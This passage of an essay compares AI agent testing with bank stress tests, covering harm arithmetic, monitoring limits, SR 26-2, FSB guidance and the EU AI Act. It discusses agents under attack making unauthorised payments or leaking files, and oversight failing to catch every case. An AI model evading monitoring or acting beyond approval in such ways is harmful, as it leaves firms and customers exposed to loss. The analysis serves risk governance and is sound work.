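The probability of harm depends on how many steps the agent takes without review. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent in 100 steps and 18.1 percent in 200. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, although they write that it more than doubles it. Severity is the harm the firm can't undo. Suppose a mistake costs £50 per account, and the firm notices in time in 80 percent of cases and can then undo half of the harm. It recovers 40 percent on average, which leaves £30 per account. If the agent can reach 20 accounts, the expected harm in a session of 100 steps is about £57.

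Multiplying averages in this way can seriously understate the harm, because one attack may increase every factor in the formula at once. Suppose that in nine sessions out of ten an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action and can reach 100 accounts. In the tenth session it is under attack, which raises the chance to 1 in 100 and the reach to 1,000 accounts. Multiplying the average chance by the average reach gives 0.36 harmed accounts per session, but the true average is 1.09, three times as many. Banks call this problem "wrong-way risk". In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, the true figure was 2.1 times the simple product.

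The formula also requires all harms to be measured in a single unit, but an agent may leak a customer's records, pay the wrong person and break a rule in the same session. Courts and insurers put a price on leaked data and even on injuries, so Nagaraj and Lee go too far when they say that no defensible exchange rate exists between such harms. Still, the prices are disputed, and a firm that chooses its own prices can make almost any agent pass.

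A bank's capital can absorb losses of every kind because they are all measured in money. Harms from AI agents have no common unit, so one safeguard can't replace another. Extra staff to review an agent's payments, for example, can't recover a file the agent has already sent to a stranger. Some harms are also permanent, so a reserve can't undo them.

Testing an agent then produces a list of acceptable arrangements instead of a single ratio. A firm might accept an agent that can pay up to £1,000 if a person checks one payment in ten, or an agent with a limit of £100 and no checks. It might also decide that no amount of checking afterwards justifies letting an agent delete the only backup. Supervisors can rank 32 banks by their capital ratios after a stress test, but anyone ranking agents must first decide which harms matter more.

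### No lender of last resort and a short life

The Bank of England stopped the 2022 gilt crisis largely by promising to buy gilts. No institution can step in similarly to make a failing AI system behave well. Switching the system off doesn't retrieve a file that has already leaked, so an AI tester who wrongly passes a system has less to fall back on than a bank supervisor.

Kathryn Judge argued that American supervisors could publish bad stress-test results in 2009 because public money was available to support the banks. An AI tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model that many hospitals use has no similar backing. If the tester publishes the details, attackers may exploit the flaw before anyone can fix it, and if the developer withdraws the model, the hospitals may have no substitute. But the tester doesn't have to guess whether a government will rescue the model, while uncertainty about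 rescues makes bank risk hard to assess.

AI evaluation results also go out of date faster than bank stress test results. A test that takes six months is of little use if the developer replaces the model after four. Bank results go out of date too, as the Bank of England found when hedge funds' borrowing changed between its exercise and its report.

One advantage of rapid replacement is that testers soon learn whether their methods work. The researchers at OpenAI who forecast misbehaviour by replaying old conversations could check their method against four releases in one series of models, whereas a supervisor may have to wait decades to check a forecast of a banking crisis. This advantage applies to common kinds of misbehaviour, but testers learn little from frequent releases about disasters that no release has yet caused.

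### When the banks use the AI

The two subjects overlap when financial firms hand decisions to AI systems. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish routine supervision from the prevention of crises. Routine tasks such as detecting fraud provide plenty of data, the rules stay mostly fixed, and a single mistake does little harm. In crises, data are scarce, firms change their behaviour when the rules change, and a mistake can be catastrophic. They expect that success on routine tasks will lead people to trust AI with tasks for which it is less suited. An agent may have handled a million ordinary payments, none of them during a panic.

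They also doubt that supervisors could watch for every danger, because a supervisor has to guard every loophole and someone who wants to evade control needs to find only one. Closer monitoring also produces false alarms. A supervisor who follows 1,000 warning signs, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, can expect about ten false alarms a month.

Cecchetti and colleagues put the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that could endanger the financial system, followed by the small number of providers and the similarity of their models. They call their list speculative and incomplete. They think much of the danger comes from how firms choose to use AI, which regulators can influence. They suggest adjusting capital requirements and central bank lending, labelling financial products that use AI, and making AI providers bear some of the losses. So central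 banks could still lend to a bank hurt by an AI failure, but they couldn't repair the AI system.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring, spare systems and the ability to reverse mistakes, which all take effect after an agent has acted, can't reduce harm that is both shared and irreversible. They find that only prevention can, by limiting how many firms depend on one model or by making the worst actions impossible. This mathematical result assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action, but it can when a person has to approve a large payment before it leaves the bank. The result is therefore most convincing for agents that act faster than anyone can check them.

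Limiting dependence on one model would also have a drawback. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that the market tends towards a few large suppliers because training a model is so expensive. A rule that spread banks across more suppliers might push some of them towards weaker models. Cecchetti and colleagues add that freely available models could reduce concentration but might escape oversight. Nobody has measured which danger is greater, and Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers only to illustrate the mathematics.

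### What current rules ask for

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. It covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its own risk management.

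The exclusion makes some sense because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and an agent acts instead of just estimating. But it leaves a gap where the technology is changing fastest. Four months later, Nagaraj and Lee still based their comparison on the 2011 guidance, although its replacement excludes the agents they discuss. The OCC, one of the other two agencies, promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) a request for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents "in the near future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described that request as planned.

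SR 26-2 treats interaction between the models it covers as a risk, and advises banks to consider how their models depend on one another and whether they share data or assumptions. A bank can do this for its own models, but it can't see which models its competitors use. Supervisors could find out by comparing the lists of models that banks commonly keep, though the guidance doesn't advise banks to include AI agents on those lists. The guidance is also voluntary, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

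The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, addressed AI agents in a draft it published in June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft sets out 12 practices for financial firms. The FSB (2026) said in its announcement that the practices were not an international standard and that it had not designed them for the recent risks from the most advanced models.

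The FSB's final report, published on 15 October, advises firms to specify clearly when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that firms should both test AI systems and keep monitoring them, with more effort where the risk is higher. Monitoring matters because agents can change when they gain new tools or instructions, as the final report notes in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

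The FSB (2026) states on its consultation page that responsible adoption by firms reduces risks to the financial system. This is true when a careless firm becomes careful, but if 100 careful banks each test the available models and all choose the best one, their responsible choices create a shared weakness. Two of the 12 practices deal with cyber risks and outside suppliers. They may help a bank prepare for a supplier's failure, but the bank can't learn from them how many other banks would fail at the same moment.

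The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the Union. After release, the developer must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Unlike a drug company, the developer doesn't need a regulator's permission to release its product, but the European Commission can later evaluate the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

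The Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to how far their effects could spread. In banking, economists use the term for the danger that a whole system fails, which may come from many modest institutions doing the same thing. Ten small pricing agents that together keep prices high might pose no systemic risk under the Act. A developer must consider how people will use its own model, but has little means of learning how that model will react to a competitor's. Cecchetti and colleagues likewise think current rules, including the Act, concentrate on protecting individuals and may not do enough about risks to the system.

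### What an evaluation report can claim

None of these rules provides standard wording for reporting the result of an AI test. SR 26-2 comes closest, although it excludes the most relevant systems. It advises banks to understand a model's limits and tell users about them, analyse any new use separately, and keep checking performance. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

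Consider a bank that wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A report might say: "Extensive testing has shown that the payment agent is safe." A reader can't tell from this what the testers tried or when the claim would stop being true. A more careful version would be:

"In 3,000 test sessions, each with a different invoice drawn at random from those the bank received in August, version 4 of the agent made no unauthorised payment. For similar invoices, the rate of unauthorised payments is probably below 1 in 1,000. The agent worked alone, suppliers did not adapt their invoices to it, and the test did not include other banks using the same agent. The result no longer applies if the bank changes the model, its instructions or its tools, lets agents exchange messages, or raises the payment limit above £10,000, or if other large banks adopt the agent. The payments team compares every payment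 with the original order within a day and can switch the agent off."

A paragraph of conditions gives a manager more information for deciding whether to use the agent than the yes or no she may have wanted. At 100 payments a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean at most about one wrong payment every ten days, each of no more than £10,000. She, not the testers, can judge whether the bank can bear that. Her staff can also use the conditions to see which changes require a new test.

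The sentence about the payments team should be written as carefully as the one about the test. If the team read only 200 sessions a week, it would have about an 18 percent chance each week of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions. Comparing every payment with its order would be much more likely to catch an unauthorised payment, but it would miss a leaked file.

The bank can check most of the conditions itself, but it can't see whether its competitors have started to use the same agent. The supplier knows who its customers are, and a supervisor could ask for this information. The bank could also require the supplier, by contract, to tell it when the agent's market share passes a certain level. If nobody has agreed to track how widely the agent is used, the report should say so.
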